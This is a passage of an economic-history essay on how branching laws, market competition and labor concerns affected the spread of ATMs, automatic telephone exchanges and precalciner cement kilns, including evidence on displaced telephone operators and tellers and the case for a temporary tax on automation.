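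The judges doubted that the wording of a 1927 law alone could settle the question. Read strictly, the law might one day have made a customer's home computer a branch. They deferred to the Comptroller's rule, partly because banks had already built shared networks in reliance on it. They compared Marine's fee to the charge for a phone call and refused to treat it as rent. They conceded that the line between owning a machine and using one was "perhaps arbitrary," but thought its clarity was an advantage.

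The rule changed who owned the machines. Marine could now serve customers in a town where it could not open an office, but Wegmans chose the location and decided which banks could join. By then, grocery chains were setting up networks that competed directly with the banks' own, according to *Retail Financial Services*, a report from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

The Comptroller issued a new interpretation fifteen months after the 1975 court order, and the Second Circuit approved it eight years later, but banks did not wait for the approval. According to the Second Circuit, about 40 states had also passed special laws on electronic terminals. More than 20 of these states did not count the terminals as branches, although some still limited where banks could put them.

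### Laws that allowed sharing and laws that required it

Sharing spread a machine's fixed costs over more customers, so it was valuable even where it solved no legal problem. State laws on sharing were either permissive or mandatory. A permissive law allowed banks to share machines, which mattered because competitors who run something together risk an antitrust lawsuit. A mandatory law required a bank with an off-site machine to open it to any other bank in the state that would pay a reasonable fee. Twenty-three states had mandatory laws by September 1983, according to *The Public Policy Implications of State Laws Pertaining to Automated Teller Machines* (Laderman, 1990). These laws were meant to give small banks' customers access to a technology that only large banks might be able to afford.

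In *A framework for regulating automated teller machine technology*, Trautman (1993) used a logit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how both kinds of law changed the odds that a commercial bank had adopted cash machines. Permissive laws raised the odds, which suggests that the antitrust risk had been discouraging some banks. Mandatory laws lowered the odds for small banks, which they were supposed to help. Trautman concluded that required sharing suits banks that compete at similar locations better than banks in different places.

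Mandatory sharing laws could have discouraged companies from founding networks. Critics argued that regulators would judge what fee was reasonable by looking at networks that had succeeded. Suppose a network costs $1 million to build and has an even chance of failing. Its founders need $2 million back from a success to break even on average. A regulator who sees only the successful network might think $1.1 million is generous. At that price the founders would expect to lose $450,000, so they would not build it. The Justice Department similarly complained that required sharing rewarded companies for letting others take the first risk.

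Trautman's result also has a more benign explanation. A small bank whose customers can use a large bank's machines has less reason to buy its own, so fewer small banks might adopt machines even if their customers were better served. Laderman offers some evidence against this explanation. She counted the cards customers held in each of the 50 states in 1987 and found that mandatory sharing was associated with about 36 percent fewer cards in a state with 342 banks, the average for states with such a law.

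That effect is large but probably unreliable. Laderman found no significant effect on the number of machines, and the effect on cards disappeared when she used the laws in force in 1987 instead of 1983. States with many small banks were more likely to pass these laws, so small banks may explain both the laws and the lower number of cards. *Behind the Diffusion Curve*, another study of how banks adopted the machines, also found a negative but statistically insignificant effect of mandatory sharing.

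Banks came to share their machines without being forced to. By 1983 every state had institutions in shared networks. The proportion of machines that banks shared rose from 46 percent in 1984 to 76 percent in 1986 and 90 percent in 1988.

### How quickly the machines spread

The Federal Reserve's *Households' Access to and Use of Electronic Banking, 1989-2007* gives the number of cash machines in the United States. The last column is calculated from its figures.

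| Year | Cash machines | Machines added per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 19,000 | |
| 1982 | 36,000 | 8,500 |
| 1984 | 58,000 | 11,000 |
| 1985 | 61,000 | 3,000 |
| 1990 | 80,000 | 3,800 |
| 1995 | 123,000 | 8,600 |
| 2000 | 273,000 | 30,000 |
| 2005 | 396,000 | 24,600 |
| 2007 | 415,000 | 9,500 |

If the 2007 total counts as full adoption, cash machines took about 21 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of it, which is typical for a new technology. Growth was nearly over by 2007. Transactions had peaked around 2000, according to the Kansas City Fed, and the number of machines dipped slightly in 2006.

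The timing doesn't suggest that the branch dispute was holding back many machines by the 1980s. In that decade, banks added machines fastest before the Marine Midland decision and slowed down in the year it came. The much larger growth of the late 1990s began about ten years after the courts settled the question. The decision confirmed what banks were already doing, so it gave them little reason to buy machines faster.

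These counts begin in 1980, after the years when the law was most restrictive. For the 1970s, the best evidence is the 1975 survey of national banks. According to Smith, Washington, Oregon, Virginia, Mississippi and West Virginia were among the ten states with the highest proportion of banks using the machines. None of the five allowed statewide branching then, by Jayaratne and Strahan's dates. New York and Pennsylvania, which also restricted branching, ranked 33rd and 38th. Restrictive laws therefore did not keep a state's banks from being among the first to buy a machine, although they may have kept a bank with one in its lobby from installing more around town.

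### Cost, habit and small banks

Cash machines were expensive to run. In the late 1980s, buying and installing one cost about $25,000 to $30,000, but armored cars and data processing could add $200,000 a year to the cost of a bank's system. That $200,000 comes to $2 per transaction if the system handles 100,000 transactions a year, and 20 cents if it handles a million.

By one estimate, based on costs in early 1974, a cash machine's cost per transaction kept falling until the machine handled at least 43,600 transactions a month. Few machines were ever that busy. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Rapid Rise of the ATM Card* (1990) describes ten machines at a bank in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the largest group at one site. Customers lined up to use them, and each machine averaged 19,000 transactions a month.

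Customers also reduced the savings by using machines more often than tellers and taking out less each time. If a teller withdrawal costs the bank $1 and a machine withdrawal costs 40 cents, a customer who replaces one $100 visit with four of $25 raises the bank's cost from $1 to $1.60. Laderman cites research that found a dollar withdrawn from a machine cost banks significantly more than a dollar withdrawn from a teller. Banks could still profit by charging fees or attracting new customers.

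Many people were slow to start using the machines. Around 1988, estimates of the share of households with a card ranged from 45 to 54 percent. Thirteen percent of cardholders never used theirs, and two-thirds of those over 54 used them less than once a month or not at all. But the slow uptake seems to have surprised few banks. In the 1975 survey, only 22 percent of the banks with machines reported less use than they had expected. The most common answer was that interest had grown slowly but steadily.

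The early technology was also limited. In the mid-1970s, some terminals had no direct connection to the bank's computer and recorded transactions on tape, which the bank read later. Invention & Technology's *Dollars Ex Machina* describes the 1969 American cash dispenser as only a first step toward the full machine its developer had in mind.

Branching law caused none of these obstacles, but it made some of them worse. Saloner and Shepard (1995), in *Adoption of Technologies with Network Effects*, studied when banks adopted cash machines between 1972 and 1979. Banks with more branches adopted sooner, since a card is more useful when it works in more places. Banks with more deposits also adopted sooner, but the number of branches mattered more. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, also found that larger banks adopted sooner, as did banks with fewer local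 competitors. A state that kept its banks small and limited them to one office or one county was therefore likely to get cash machines later, even if its laws never mentioned the machines.

The same restrictions gave banks a reason to want the machines as substitutes for the branches they couldn't open. *Behind the Diffusion Curve* found that banks were more likely to adopt them where a state prohibited or restricted branching but allowed off-site machines. Laderman's results support this less clearly. Unit banking was associated with fewer machines in states with few banks, and with more machines only in states with very many banks, which in practice meant Texas. When a unit-banking state also restricted where machines could go, she found no sign of extra cards. The effect of branching law on adoption therefore depended a good deal on whether the state treated a machine as a branch.

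### What changed when the limits went

Between 1978 and 1992 most of the remaining states lifted their branching limits, partly because of cash machines. The machines made it easier for customers to use a distant bank, so the limits protected local banks less, and those banks had less reason to lobby for them.

Beard, Caudill and Gropper (1997), in *The diffusion of production processes in the U.S. banking industry*, looked at how quickly banks moved to cheaper ways of working in general. They could not observe which methods a bank used, so they fitted two cost curves to data on banks' spending and estimated what share of banks followed the cheaper one:

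| | 1982 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| States without branching limits | 54% | 68% |
| Unit-banking states | 50% | 58% |

The cheaper methods gained 14 percentage points in states without limits and 8 points in unit-banking states. The difference is modest, and some of the gain may have come from costly banks leaving the sample rather than from banks changing their methods. The banks volunteered their data, the largest ones were missing, and the sample was not necessarily the same each year. Jayaratne and Strahan found that better-run banks grew at the expense of weaker ones once states allowed branching, and they credit this for much of the improvement in efficiency.

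The cash machine networks changed much more. Their number fell from 150 in 1985 to 42 in 1997, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Consolidation of ATM Networks*. Excluding networks that served only credit unions and savings banks, there were about 120 at the peak in the mid-1980s and fewer than 30 in 2006, according to Hayashi, Li and Wang's *Innovation, Deregulation, and the Life Cycle of a Financial Service Industry* (2017). *The Murky World of Network Mergers* (1998) reports that antitrust officials mostly allowed the networks to merge.

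Two things happened to the networks at about the same time. Bank deregulation and the Marine Midland decision let them grow, and debit cards, which customers could use to pay in shops, made a large network more valuable. Hayashi and colleagues built a model of the industry, fitted it to records of 132 networks, and used it to estimate what would have happened with only one of the changes. The table gives the economic benefit of the industry 25 years later, where 100 is the benefit before either change:

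| | Without debit cards | With debit cards |
|---|---|---|
| Without deregulation | 100 | 170 |
| With deregulation | 145 | 253 |

Debit cards caused most of the fall in the number of networks, because networks that didn't offer them could no longer compete. Deregulation explains little of that fall, but it cut costs and prices by letting networks serve customers through fewer, larger banks. It was worth 83 points with debit cards and 45 without them. Hayashi and colleagues assume that the legal limit on a network's size barely mattered while networks were small. This assumption fits the machine counts, but it means their model can't test whether the limit slowed the first machines.

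### Britain had no branching limits

British banks could open offices anywhere in the country, and they began using cash dispensers in 1967, two years before the American dispenser of 1969. The first machines needed no large network, though, and later ones required a great deal of other work. In *A Business and Technological History of the ATM in the United Kingdom*, Bátiz-Lazo describes how British banks moved their entire branch networks onto computers that updated accounts immediately. Much of the work of automating Bell's switches also lay outside the machines.

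Gourlay and Pentecost (2002), in *The Determinants of Technology Diffusion*, followed the adoption of cash machines by British financial firms from 1972 to 1997. How soon a firm adopted them depended on its size, growth and profits, what it had learned, and how it expected prices to change. Most of these factors would have mattered in the United States under any branching law, and American law clearly affected only size.

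By the end of the 1980s, the United States was not far behind the rest of the world in adopting cash machines. In 1989 it had 72,600 of the world's 283,300 machines, or about a quarter, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The world total includes many poorer countries where banks had less reason to replace tellers. Still, the American share would probably have been much smaller if branching laws had delayed the machines by a decade or more.

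## Does a monopoly automate faster than competing firms?

The evidence is mixed. American cement plants with few competitors nearby replaced their old kilns sooner than plants with many. But in the telephone industry, Bell's small competitors installed automatic exchanges more than twenty years before Bell did.

A monopoly can spread the cost of a machine over more output, and no competitor can force it to pass on the savings. Each competing firm produces less, but it risks losing customers to a firm that automates first.

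### What competitors do to the savings

A telephone monopoly that handles two million calls would save $20,000 a year with a machine that costs $10,000 a year. If three companies split those calls equally, each would save only about $6,700 with the same machine, which is less than it costs, so each would keep its operators.

This leaves out the customers that a firm can win by cutting its costs. Macher, Miller and Osborne (2017), in *Finding Mr. Schumpeter*, include them in a model where each firm chooses how much to produce, given what the others produce. If one firm buys the machine and the others change nothing, its yearly gain before paying for the machine is

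*saving per unit × output × 2N / (N + 1)*

Here *N* is the number of firms, and output is the average of what the firm makes with and without the machine. The last term rises from 1 for a monopoly toward 2 for a firm with many competitors, because a firm with lower costs takes sales from the others. But extra competitors usually reduce the firm's output enough to outweigh this rise.

Suppose customers buy 10 − *P* thousand units a year at a price of *P* dollars, and a unit costs $4 to make by hand or $3 by machine:

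| Number of firms | Gain to the first firm that buys the machine | Gain to the last firm that buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,250 | $3,250 |
| 2 | $3,110 | $2,670 |
| 3 | $2,810 | $2,060 |
| 5 | $2,360 | $1,250 |

If the machine costs $2,500 a year, a monopoly buys it, and so do both firms in a market of two. In a market of three, only one firm buys it, because a second would gain just $2,440. In a market of five, no firm buys it. But customers don't necessarily benefit from the monopoly's automation, because the monopoly charges $6.50 a unit with the machine, while the five firms charge $5 without it.

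Competition can still speed up early adoption. When only one firm in three can use the machine profitably, each has a reason to buy it before the others. In some versions of the model, more competitors led to faster adoption at first but less adoption in the end. Macher and colleagues also note that a monopoly may be slower to innovate when the new technology would replace profits it already earns.

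### Cement plants with more competitors upgraded less

Macher and colleagues tested the model on the American cement industry. Cement is expensive to truck, so a plant competes mainly with others in its region. From 1974, plants could install a precalciner kiln, which heats the raw materials before they enter the main kiln and uses 25 to 35 percent less energy. The investment is large, since a modern plant costs about $800 million.

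The study followed 460 older kilns from 1973 to 2013. Owners replaced 144 with precalciner kilns, closed 244, and were still running the other 72 at the end. For each kiln, Macher and colleagues counted the competing plants within about 400 miles, adjusting the distance for the price of gasoline. They then estimated how that number affected the chance that the owner would replace the kiln in a given year.

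Strong demand in a region attracts both competitors and investment, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Macher and colleagues therefore predicted the current number of competing plants from the number twenty years earlier, assuming that old conditions no longer affect today's profits. With this correction, 10 percent more competitors lowered the chance of an upgrade by 14 to 24 percent, more than twice the uncorrected estimate. The average kiln had about 21 competitors and a 1.8 percent chance of an upgrade each year, so two more competitors would lower that chance to around 1.4 or 1.5 percent.

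Plants with few competitors also responded more to fuel prices. When the available fuel saving rose by $6.60 a metric ton, the yearly chance of an upgrade rose by nearly five percentage points for a plant with no competitors, but by much less for a plant with thirty. The figure for plants with no competitors is less certain because there were few of them.

These results support the argument about scale, but they don't show that competition slowed the whole industry's move to precalciner kilns. Plants with more competitors were also more likely to close their old kilns, which raised precalciner kilns' share of the remaining capacity. That share reached 74 percent by 2013, but the study did not estimate how quickly it would have grown with fewer competitors. Precalciner kilns save fuel rather than labor, so unions had no reason to resist them.

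### Bell's competitors automated first

Bell's original patents expired in 1894. About 6,000 independent telephone companies started within three years, and by 1907 they had about half the market, according to Price. Purple Motes' *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* (2010), citing the historian Kenneth Lipartito, reports that in 1915 the independents had about 400,000 automatic lines and Bell had none. The figure for Bell is probably slightly too low, because Bell used automatic equipment as a stopgap in some small places. The independents mostly used operators too. They had about a third of the country's telephones, so if the total was around 11 million, roughly one in nine of their lines was automatic.

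Large firms usually adopt a new production technology first. Sullivan and Wang (2017), in *Internet Banking*, studied American banks that operated in a single state. In 2003, 90.5 percent of those with more than $300 million in deposits let customers make transactions online, compared with 10.5 percent of those with less than $25 million. A website costs about the same for a bank of any size, so a large bank recovers the cost more easily.

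Price argues that the reversal in telephones happened because early automatic equipment became more expensive per customer as a network grew and the number of possible connections rose. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this same growth in connections meant automation saved the most in large cities. The two arguments are compatible if they apply to different periods. The early machines suited a small town with one exchange but were hard to use in a city with several. After Bell's engineers solved that problem, the rising cost of operators in large cities mattered more.

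The cost of night operators in small exchanges also explains part of the reversal, but only part, because some independents installed automatic exchanges in cities as large as Chicago. A new company had no switchboards to scrap and no existing service to reorganize, which had been one of Bell's main obstacles. It also needed to stand out from Bell, which advertised the quality of its operators, so the independents advertised privacy, lower costs and freedom from operators' mistakes.

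The independents were also the main market for Strowger's equipment. Bell had its own manufacturer and had ignored his offer. If Bell had kept its monopoly after 1894, Strowger's company would have had almost no American customers in those years.

Bell eventually beat the independents, partly because it controlled long-distance service and offered it only to companies in its own system. It bought many of the independents, and by 1932 it served nearly 80 percent of American telephones. Some of the exchanges it bought were automatic, and its engineers learned from running them. By 1920, soon after the Norfolk exchange opened, 2 percent of Bell's telephones were automatic, many of them probably in exchanges it had bought.

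Bell therefore automated little while competition was strongest and began in earnest once it had mostly won. This doesn't show that monopoly caused the change, because by then the machines had improved and operators' wages had risen. But competition from companies with automatic exchanges was clearly not enough to make Bell install its own.

Feigenbaum and Gross think more competition would probably have slowed Bell's automation by splitting its volume, and they cite the cement study as a parallel. Their way of counting connections strengthens this argument. A single company with 45,000 subscribers in a city has about a billion possible connections. If two companies with separate networks split the subscribers equally, each has about 250 million, so together they would save half as much as the single company by automating, and they would need two sets of machinery.

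However, the size of the exchange mattered more than the size of the company. In 1936 the average automatic exchange served about 5,900 telephones, more than twice as many as the average manual one. Purple Motes also found that, among companies with more than 1,000 telephones and some automatic equipment in 1939, larger companies did not have a significantly higher share of automatic telephones. Three of the five companies that were more than 90 percent automatic had fewer than 10,000 telephones. The comparison leaves out companies with no automatic equipment, many of them small, so it understates the advantage of size. Still, it suggests that one company per town would have provided most of the necessary scale, without a national monopoly.

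### Cash machines and local competition

The bank studies separate a bank's size from *concentration*, the extent to which a few banks dominate a local market. Even a tiny bank can be the only one in town.

Hannan and McDowell (1984) found that larger banks and banks in more concentrated markets adopted cash machines sooner, which fits the argument about scale. They estimated the *hazard rate*, the chance that a bank without a machine will get one in the next period. If 100 banks have no machine and eight buy one this year, the hazard rate is 8 percent. The method also uses data from banks that never bought one during the study.

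*Behind the Diffusion Curve* qualifies this result, finding that concentration raised the hazard rate only while a small proportion of the banks in a market had machines. The study accounted for adoption dates being grouped into broad periods and did not assume that the hazard rate followed a fixed pattern over time. Its results changed noticeably under the more restrictive methods of some earlier studies, so it is probably the better guide to when concentration mattered.

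It also found that a bank was more likely to buy a machine when more of its competitors had one. Another study by Hannan and McDowell (1987) found the same. In the cement model, by contrast, each purchase makes a kiln less valuable to the firms that have not yet bought one. The results probably differ because a precalciner kiln only lowers costs, while a cash machine also attracts customers. A bank without one could lose depositors to a competitor that had one, so it had reason to catch up. Some of the effect may instead come from local conditions that led several banks to buy machines at about the same time.

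Automation also changed market structure, which these studies treat as a cause of automation. *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure* (Hannan and McDowell, 1990) found that local markets became more concentrated when large banks adopted cash machines and tended to become less concentrated when small banks did. *Technology and Market Power* (Miller, Osborne and colleagues, 2023) found that concentration and profit margins in the cement industry rose between 1974 and 2019 but prices did not, and attributed this to the precalciner kiln. When a concentrated industry has modern equipment, the equipment may therefore have caused the concentration.

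### A network can replace a monopoly's scale

Saloner and Shepard found that a bank's branches mattered more than its deposits. This suggests that a monopoly has a second advantage, because it gets the full benefit of each new location.

Suppose a town has 2,000 bank customers, each willing to pay $10 a year for a cash machine at the train station, and the machine costs $15,000 a year. A bank with all the customers would install it and gain $5,000 a year. If two banks had 1,000 customers each, neither would install a machine for its own customers alone, but they could profitably share one.

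*Network Externalities and Shared Electronic Banking Network Adoption* (McAndrews and Kauffman, 1993) studies a case of this kind of sharing. The nine largest banks in Connecticut founded a network called Yankee 24 in 1983, and it opened to banks in the other New England states in 1987. The paper follows banks in 96 local markets in those states until 1991, when about 47 percent had joined. Banks were more likely to join when the network was larger and when their local market had more branches. The network grew throughout the study, so the effect of its size is hard to separate from other changes over those years. But the results suggest that competing banks could get much of a monopoly's reach by cooperating.

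### Newcomers and protected incumbents

The cement and telephone results conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different kinds of firms. The cement study compares firms that already owned old kilns, and few companies built entirely new plants. Many telephone independents were new companies with nothing to replace. Fixed costs explain why a firm with more volume replaces its old equipment sooner, but not who will try a machine that the established firm has rejected, which depends partly on whether newcomers can enter the market.

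Established interests may use politics to keep a new technology out. Comin and Hobijn tested this in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2009), using data on 20 technologies in 23 countries over about two centuries. They could not observe lobbying directly, so they compared technologies that had a close predecessor to compete with and technologies that did not. The predecessor's owners and workers had something to lose, and so a reason to lobby. Political institutions that affect how easily a lobby can win protection mattered significantly more for the adoption of technologies with a close predecessor. Comin and Hobijn concluded that lobbies are an important barrier to adoption.

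Owners of working equipment also have a financial reason to wait, as Melbourne's telephone system did when its switchboards were nearly new. But that reason exists under any political system, so it can't easily explain why institutions mattered more for these technologies. Barriers of this kind could be costly because most companies improve their technology by obtaining what already exists elsewhere rather than doing their own research (Comin and Mestieri 2014).

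In the American cases, the opponents of a new technology were often competitors. Barge companies fought Southern Railway's grain rates, and independent banks sued to stop off-site cash machines. A monopoly has fewer such opponents, so it can often automate faster once it wants to. But if it prefers to wait, its customers can't switch to a company that has automated. Pacific Telephone's customers couldn't switch in 1979, and the pressure to automate came from the California commission.

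## Who gained and who lost when rollout was slow?

Slow rollout mainly helped people who already held the jobs, especially older workers who planned to stay. It made little difference to young people looking for a first job, and it often left customers worse off. The best evidence comes from telephone operators, because Bell converted similar towns at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar factory town ten miles away, kept its manual exchange until March 1939.

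Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used differences like this one to measure how a cutover affected women's jobs. As in their work on Bell's reorganization, they compared smaller cities with and without a cutover. This comparison covered 2,846 cities, 261 of which had a cutover before the 1940 census.

### Young women looking for work

About 90 percent of the telephone industry's operators were white women born in the United States. After a cutover, the number of these women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. The number of operators of all ages fell less, because the remaining long-distance and information work needed more experienced women, who tended to be older.

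The cutover removed nearly 2 percent of young women's jobs in a typical city. Because operators came and went quickly, a much larger share of women would have held one of those jobs at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that almost 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

Even so, the share of young women with jobs did not measurably fall after a cutover. The shares who were married, in school or raising children did not measurably change either. Other employers, mainly offices and restaurants, hired the women who would otherwise have become operators. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if these women had spread across the existing occupations in proportion to each occupation's size.

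| Share of employed young women working as | Change after a cutover (percentage points) | Change if they had spread out evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.52 | |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.54 | +0.18 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.83 | +0.06 |

The two gains add up to about nine-tenths of the loss and are much larger than an even spread would produce. Employers seem to have found new uses for the kind of worker Bell no longer hired. Newspaper advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20 percent after cutovers, though those for secretaries and stenographers did not. Women in their early twenties often moved into office jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work, while teenagers were more likely to end up in lower-paid work such as waitressing.

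The finding on total employment is less certain than the one on operators. The estimated effect is close to zero, but a fall in young women's employment as large as the number of operator jobs lost can't be ruled out at the usual confidence level. Employment did fall after cutovers in cities where young women had fewer other jobs to move into. These were cities that relied on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, and cities that the Depression hit hardest.

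### Women who already worked the switchboards

To find out what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 of them over ten years, from one census to the next. Historians usually link census records by matching names, which fails for women who changed theirs at marriage, so Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their own ancestors. They compared operators in cities with and without a cutover, and also compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in her neighborhood.

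| Outcome ten years later | Effect of a cutover |
|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | 8 percentage points less likely |
| Still working, for women over 25 at the start | 7 points less likely |
| In a different occupation or industry, for those still working | 11 points more likely |

The 8-point fall is about a third of the share of operators who would otherwise have stayed in the job. Most women left the job within ten years even where Bell kept manual switchboards, so the cutover changed the careers of only some of them. The change hurt older women most. Among those over 25, leaving the workforce accounts for more than half of the lost operator jobs, while the effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

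Operators who kept working after a cutover often moved to lower-paying occupations. Feigenbaum and Gross ranked occupations by what women in them typically earned in 1940. Over ten years, operators who went through a cutover moved to occupations that paid 5 percent less on average, while operators elsewhere moved to ones that paid 8 percent more. Because the ranking uses typical earnings and not each woman's own wage, it misses anyone who earned less in the same kind of job.

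A delay of ten years or more therefore helped career operators a good deal but girls still at school very little. The study compares cities, though, so it can't show what would have happened if Bell had converted the whole country in a few years. Offices and restaurants might have struggled to hire so many women at once, as they did in the worst-hit cities of the Depression.

In Levy Yeyati's model of AI adoption (*Too Fast to Adjust*, 2026), the total number of displaced workers is the same however fast firms adopt the technology, but only a limited number can retrain at once. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs and training programs can take 100 a year. If the losses are spread over ten years, everyone gets a place. If they all come within two years, 500 people a year compete for 100 places, and some permanently give up looking for work.

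### How Bell used turnover

An internal AT&T memo from 1930 put operator turnover at up to 40 percent a year. A cutover took two or three years to prepare, so Bell could shrink its permanent staff in that time without dismissing many people.

Suppose an exchange has 100 operators and will need 30 after the cutover. If 40 percent leave each year and the company hires no permanent replacements, 60 remain after one year, 36 after two and 22 after three, so the company would reach its target without dismissing any permanent operators. The exchange still needs 100 operators until the cutover, though, so the company has to fill the gaps with temporary staff. If only 20 percent leave each year, 51 permanent operators remain after three years, and the company has to dismiss or transfer about 20 of them.

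Turnover did not protect everyone. In 1933 the Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, published a survey of 78 operators displaced by dial service in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries, including shops, offices and private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of the women who found work had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before. The company had asked the local chamber of commerce for help finding them jobs, partly because the group was large enough to attract public attention.

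The women most exposed to a cutover were those who hadn't already left. A company that relies on turnover to cut jobs loses mostly people who were going to leave anyway, and those who remain tend to have the most to lose.

### Tellers kept their jobs until the branches closed

Cash machines are the usual example of automation that did not destroy jobs. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that the average urban branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling bank services. Fortune (2026) describes total teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010.

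Bessen's figures imply a small loss of teller jobs in cities. Cutting tellers per branch from 20 to 13 is a 35 percent reduction, so with 43 percent more branches, total teller jobs would be about 93 percent of their old level. Banks would have needed 54 percent more branches to keep the number of urban teller jobs unchanged.

It is also unclear how much of the growth in branches ATMs caused. States were lifting their limits on branching around the same time, which let many banks open new offices. In an interview quoted by the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Bessen himself says that banks wanted more branches partly because of deregulation. If the limits had stayed, ATMs might have cut teller jobs much sooner. Lifting them may have protected tellers more than the slow spread of ATMs did.

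Telephone operators had no such protection. Dial did little to increase demand for telephone service, because the switch to dial usually came with higher prices and saved callers little time. AT&T estimated the saving at 2.4 seconds a call, which Feigenbaum and Gross convert to less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone.

Tellers lost this protection when customers stopped visiting branches. The number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed. The number of tellers fell from about 608,000 in 2006 to 560,000 in 2010. By 2025 it was 339,200, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, down 39 percent since 2010. The Bureau expects it to fall another 13 percent by 2035, to 294,500. It attributes the decline to online and mobile banking, more capable cash machines, and video kiosks that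 let one teller serve customers in several places.

Teller jobs are projected to fall by about 4,500 a year, while the Bureau expects 26,800 openings a year from tellers who retire or change occupation. Banks as a whole could therefore make the cuts without dismissing anyone, although a teller whose branch closes may not live near another that is hiring.

### What the delays cost

Around 1959, while campaigning to change their work rules, the American railroads claimed that unneeded labor cost them $500 million a year. Firemen can account for only part of that sum. The 1963 arbitration award covered about 30,000 firemen's posts, so each post would have had to cost nearly $17,000 a year to make up the whole $500 million. A Pacific longshoreman on the basic wage earned about $5,100 for a full year of 35-hour weeks in 1960. At that rate, 30,000 firemen would have cost about $150 million. Firemen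 may have been paid more, but probably not three times as much, so most of the $500 million would have to come from other work rules.

The railroads' figure also depends on which work counts as unneeded, and even the neutral arbitrators of 1963 thought firemen's work useful. The figure measures the cost to the railroads, which is larger than the cost to the country. A fireman's wages were income to him, so the country lost only what he would have produced in another job, which could have been very little if he was 55 and lived in a railroad town.

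Customers' losses are easier to estimate in two of the other cases. Southern Railway offered some grain shippers a rate cut of roughly 60 percent, but regulators and courts blocked it for nearly two years. During that time, those shippers paid about two and a half times the proposed price or used another carrier.

In California, Pacific Telephone's computer systems for customer service were expected to save $60 million a year and cut 2,200 jobs. The state commission postponed the deadline from the end of 1982 to the end of 1984, forgoing as much as $120 million in savings, or about $55,000 for each job kept two years longer. Customers would have been no worse off if the company had installed the systems on time and paid each displaced worker $55,000. The workers could also have started looking for other jobs two years earlier. These figures overstate customers' losses because they assume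 that the full savings would have begun at once and reached customers immediately.

Subscribers seem to have lost less from the delay in dial service, at least in small towns, because dial saved them little time and usually cost more.

### The economic case for slowing down

In these cases, any benefit to workers came from rules that mostly had other purposes. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) argue that a government should slow automation deliberately, with a temporary tax on the use of machines that replace workers.

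In their model, a new technology can do certain jobs and gets cheaper every year. Wages fall in those jobs and rise elsewhere. The affected workers could earn more in another occupation, but only a few manage to switch each year. Everyone gains in the long run, so the problem is the income that the affected workers lose while they wait to switch.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the model to the automation of routine jobs, such as clerical, sales and factory work, in the United States from the mid-1980s. Using wage data, they estimated that 2.7 percent of affected workers moved to an unaffected job each year. They assumed that another 2 percent left each year as younger generations replaced older ones. At those rates, more than 60 percent would still be in an affected job after ten years.

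A small tax on machines helps because it prevents only the least useful purchases. Suppose a machine costs $100 and replaces $102 of labor. A 5 percent tax raises its price to $105, so the firm keeps its workers and the economy loses only $2. Firms still buy machines that replace $150 of labor, and the government can give the tax revenue to households. The tax also holds up wages for everyone still in the affected jobs. A higher tax prevents purchases that would save more, so the loss grows faster than the gain.

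Their formula for the best tax rate adds up the effects on different groups of workers. The part for the affected workers is

*tax rate = (their total wages ÷ spending on the machines) × (extra value of a dollar to them) × (percentage fall in their wages when machine use rises by 1 percent)*

Suppose the affected workers together earn four times as much as firms spend on the machines, a dollar is worth 10 percent more to them than to the average household, and 1 percent more machines lowers their wages by 0.2 percent. The tax is then 4 × 0.10 × 0.2, or 8 percent. Once most of them have changed jobs and machine spending has grown, the wages of those who remain might total half of that spending. The tax then falls to 1 percent, because fewer people benefit from it.

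Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on automating routine jobs was 7.5 to 10 percent between 1985 and 1995, falling to 1 percent by 2020 in the version with the quickest decline. In their detailed results, the starting rate ranges from 7 to 16 percent, depending on whether workers can borrow or share risks with one another. The "temporary" tax lasts about 35 years. Without it, automation lowers the welfare of affected workers by the equivalent of 1 to 3 percent of their consumption and raises everyone else's by 8 percent. The tax raises the affected workers' welfare by 2 to 4 points and lowers everyone else's by 1 or 2.

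If workers can save, the best policy works much like advance notice. It prevents almost all automation for the first four or five years so that they have time to save and look for other work. Bell's operators had two or three years between the decision to convert an exchange and the cutover, though the company may not have told them at the start.

Taxing the use of a technology has different effects from slowing its invention. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, making the technology improve half as fast reduced welfare by 0.42 percent, even with no tax in place. Slower progress makes every machine worse, including the most valuable ones, and raises no revenue. The model assumes that technology improves at the same pace however many firms use it. If firms learn by using machines, a tax would also slow improvement, and the case for it would be weaker.

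The case for a slow rollout also depends on how slowly workers leave the affected jobs. Lehr and Restrepo studied Colombia, which cut its tariffs sharply within two years of starting its trade reform in 1990. They found that such a fast reform would have made sense only if workers left the affected industries at about 20 percent a year, rather than the 3 percent they estimated. Operator turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, which suggests that slowing the switch to dial would have done little for the average operator, though those who left may not have found equally good jobs. The case is much stronger for the older operators who stayed.

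By keeping up wages in a declining job, the tax also gives people less reason to leave. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the tax should end sooner, and in some versions of their model the government should subsidize the machines by 2020.

### Does the case depend on helping the losers?

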